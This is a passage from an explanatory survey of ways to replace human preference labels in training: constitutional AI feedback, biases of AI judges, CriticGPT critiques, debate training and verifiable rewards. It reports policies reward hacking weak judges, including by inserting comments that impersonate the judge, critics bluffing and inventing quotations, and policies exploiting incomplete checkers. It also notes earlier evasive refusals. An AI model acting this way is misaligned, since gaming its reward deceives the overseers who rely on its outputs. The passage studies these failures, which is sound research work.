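1. A model trained with RLHF only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a model generated another 140,335 in the same manner.
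2. The same model receives a randomly chosen principle, criticises its own response and writes a revision. It does this four times for each prompt.
3. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then reads a randomly chosen principle and picks the response that fits it better.
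5. The researchers train a reward model on these AI comparisons of harm and on human comparisons of helpfulness, and optimise the fine-tuned model against it.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and revises its answer to advise against it. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. With large models, the revisions were almost as harmless when the researchers skipped the critique.

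Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 comparisons made by AI and 135,296 made by humans. A developer can change the definition of harm by rewriting a principle instead of buying new labels, and the researchers did this when the model's answers became too accusatory. Outsiders can also read the 16 principles, although the researchers say they chose them ad hoc.

The feedback model gives a probability for each response, and the reward model learns to match it, which worked much better than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 points and a label of 60% to only 0.41, so the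 limit keeps overconfident judgements from dominating the reward.

Crowdworkers found the policy trained on AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human comparisons of harm, and about as helpful. It also explained its objections instead of giving a stock refusal. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the labelers who produced the older harm data had rewarded evasive answers, while Bai and colleagues told the new evaluators to prefer an explanation. The result shows that written principles can correct a habit learned from human labels, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

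Over-optimisation remained a problem. With too much training, the policy became harsh or added the same reassurance to most answers, telling users that they were valued and cared for.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels. They trained one reward model on existing human comparisons and another on labels from a large PaLM 2 model, optimised a much smaller PaLM 2 policy against each, and had people judge the results.

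| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the supervised model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless responses (supervised model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Estimated price per label | $0.06 | $0.67 |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant, and in head-to-head comparisons people liked both policies equally. The AI price covers two calls to GPT-4 at 2023 rates, although PaLM 2 did the labeling. The human price is a Google Cloud rate for reading about 300 words and leaves out the cost of training labelers.

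Labels that cost a tenth as much save money and time, but they don't make the policy much better. Under the √log M law, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 1.1 million raises the ceiling on the gain in true reward by only about 10%.

The reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted 74.2% of people's choices between summaries, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on human labels, but its policy did as well. Part of the gap in accuracy arises because the test choices came from the same dataset as the human training labels. Accuracy on such a test is therefore a poor guide to which reward model will train the better policy.

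Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, using a language model to score each new response from 1 to 10. This avoids relying on a reward model that has seen only an earlier policy's responses. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time. The scoring model can still misjudge unusual text, and nobody retrains it to correct those errors.

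These tasks involve short texts that people can judge fairly well, so the results are good evidence that cheap AI labels work on ordinary requests. They don't show whether an AI judge is reliable on answers that people can't check.

### Biases of AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, but they have biases. For example, their choices can depend on the order of the responses. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, their smallest model chose the same position again in 56% of pairs, and the largest in 18%. Averaging over both orders corrects for this. If a judge always picks the first response, each response then gets 50%, so the reward model learns no preference from the pair instead of a false one.

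Swapping does not correct a bias towards the content or style of a response. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which invented references and rich formatting swayed both AI judges and people. Another study, summarised in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), found that AI judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. Tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that AI judges can favour flattery more than people do.

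AI judges can also favour their own writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls this self-preference bias and examines how it relates to response style and post-training data. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings on Arena Hard, a set of test prompts. The bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own text because the text is better. Comparing its ratings with those of other judges helps separate bias from quality, but only if the judges don't share the same preferences.

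Self-preference matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation. If the policy and the judge come from the same family of models, optimisation can reinforce tendencies they already share, which the judge will not penalise.

AI judges can also inherit labelers' preference for long, agreeable answers, because most current assistants have been through preference training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favour length in a different way from people, so AI feedback can both pass on human biases and add new ones. Wang and colleagues describe the target of AI feedback as one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. The early experiments are a weak test of whether judges inherit human biases, because Lee's PaLM 2 judges had not been through reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues produced most of their labels with a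 model that had only been pretrained.

How much these errors matter under optimisation depends on the judge. Lambert describes rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader model checks, as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used rubrics to train policies on medical and scientific questions with two graders. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

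With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the reward and the panel's score stayed close. The panel still rejected between 15% and 28% of the criteria that the strong grader newly credited during training, but this share didn't grow. A better grader can therefore prevent much of the gap between reward and panel score, at least over a training run of that length.

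### Critiques for human judges

A developer can help labelers find errors instead of replacing them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on possible faults.

To train the critic, the researchers needed answers with known errors. Contractors edited code from ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs and described each one. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used PPO to train the critic against it. Critiques were much easier to rate when the contractors knew where the bug was, and critics trained without inserted bugs did considerably worse.

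Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote the human critiques in the comparison, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. For code with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because some did not know particular software libraries.

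CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Even a fairly good critic's false alarms can outnumber the real bugs it finds. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 16 of these but also 24 of the 80 sound ones. Then 60% of its warnings are false, and a labeler who trusts them all will mark down more good programs than bad ones.

Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. The contractor started from the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people alone and had fewer false alarms than the model's own. They were no more comprehensive than the model's, so the person mainly helped by removing mistakes.

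The critic was also useful outside programming. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second labeler did so for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the 24% covers only flagged answers and a persuasive critique may have swayed some reviewers. Even so, the first labelers had evidently missed many errors.

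Catching more errors should give correctness more weight in the reward model, as in the earlier example of long and short answers. McAleese and colleagues did not test this, because training policies with and without assisted labels would have cost too much. They warn that critics may introduce consistent biases. The programs in their tests were also short, and an error spread over many files would be harder to point out.

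### Debate as a training method

A critic can also take part in training the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The judge could solve only 67% of the test problems, and the policy soon solved more.

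In the comparison condition, ordinary RLAIF, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate condition, a critic added a short argument against the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles. In these two conditions, the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. A third run rewarded correct answers directly and served as an approximate upper limit.

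| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap to the upper limit. The two-point gain is modest, and debate's effect after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before. This stability is valuable because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

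In the earlier formula for approval, a good critic lowers f, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. It can also lower t, the share of correct answers accepted, if it attacks sound solutions. The trained critic pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference in the end, because it was rewarded only for opposing them.

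The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its replies, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Giving the solver a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

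Slower learning may account for part of the delay in reward hacking, because the researchers lowered the learning rate fourfold for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. The comparison also rests on only three ordinary runs and four debate runs. The tasks were mathematical problems with definite answers, and a critic may be much less useful to a judge of advice or political argument. The judge was always a language model, so whether debate would help human labelers in the same way remains untested.

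One unsuccessful alternative had the judge pick the better of two solutions, as labelers commonly do in RLHF. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than it did when the judge saw one solution at a time, so asking for comparisons doesn't by itself protect a judge against persuasion.

### Programs that check the answer

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program compares the final answer with a known solution, runs code against tests or checks a formal proof, and usually returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then optimises the policy against this number instead of a reward model's score.

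A checkable reward removes labeler bias, because a test gives the same result whether the answer is long, flattering or confident. People still write the tests and reference answers, but they don't have to judge each response. The method covers only tasks where a program can check success, which leaves out qualities such as tact. Even in mathematics, checking only the final answer can reward a lucky guess with made-up reasoning, as Wang and colleagues note.

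An incomplete test is a new proxy for correctness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit. This matters more on harder problems. Suppose the reference policy solves an easy problem correctly in 10% of attempts and passes the tests with a wrong program in 2%. A reward of 1 or 0 multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor. Under strong optimisation, nearly all of the ideal policy's programs pass, and 17% of them are wrong. If the reference policy solves a hard problem correctly in only 0.1% of attempts and still passes with a wrong program in 2%, 95% of the ideal policy's programs are wrong.

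*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the effect in a controlled experiment that trained models with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of executable rules. Because the rules were programs, the researchers could calculate each explanation's true reward exactly. They built seven faulty checkers, each with one kind of error, and compared training on a faulty reward with training on the exact one. A checker that used a proxy for whether an explanation was sufficient lowered the true reward in every repetition, significantly in most. Another over-generous checker lowered it further. The exact measurement makes this strong evidence of reward hacking, though only for one task, one training recipe and small models.

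A reward can also cover both checked and unchecked claims. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a policy earns reward for declaring a program correct, without proof and even if the claim is false. The honest response to a faulty program is to refute it, which is harder. If a policy finds a valid counterexample in 30% of attempts and both responses earn 1 point when accepted, declaring a faulty program correct earns 1 point, while trying to refute it earns 0.3 on average. The point values are invented, but they show how a reward can favour a false claim even when every counterexample is reliably checked.

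Developers can look for such gaps before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which the developer feeds a checker many unusual inputs to find ones that it wrongly accepts. This can expose a checker that runs only the visible tests or accepts a printed message as proof of success. The policy may still find a gap that the fuzzing missed.

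### Where people still compare responses

The substitutes have different strengths, so a developer may use all of them for different parts of training.

| | AI feedback | Assisted judging | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About a tenth of the human price in Lee's estimate | Labelers' time plus a critic; debate also needs longer training | Little per response, but good tests take work |
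| Coverage | Almost any text | Tasks where a critic can point to an error; best evidence in code and mathematics | Only tasks that a program can check |
| Bias | The judge's own biases and some inherited from people | Fewer missed errors, but false alarms and the critic's biases | No labeler bias; errors in whatever the test omits |
| Resistance to optimisation | Poor with a weak judge, better with a strong one | Better than a judge alone in one debate experiment | High with an exact check, poor with an incomplete one |

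Human comparisons are hardest to replace when the aim is to find out what people want. Bai and colleagues kept them for helpfulness, and the same reason applies to style and the other subtle qualities that Lambert assigns to preference tuning. A language model can guess which of two explanations a beginner would find clearer, but someone has to ask beginners to check the guess.

Developers also need people to check the substitutes. Lee and colleagues used human judgements to compare AI labels with human labels, and CriticGPT was trained on human ratings.

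A small set of careful human comparisons could correct a larger set of cheap AI labels, as human-verified examples guided the language models in the Skywork project. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes research showing that this correction is guaranteed under certain assumptions. In practice, the right mixture is unclear. When Lee and colleagues trained a summarization policy on both kinds of label, people preferred it to the supervised model 71% of the time. The figure was 74% with human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest trying far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved policy's outputs.
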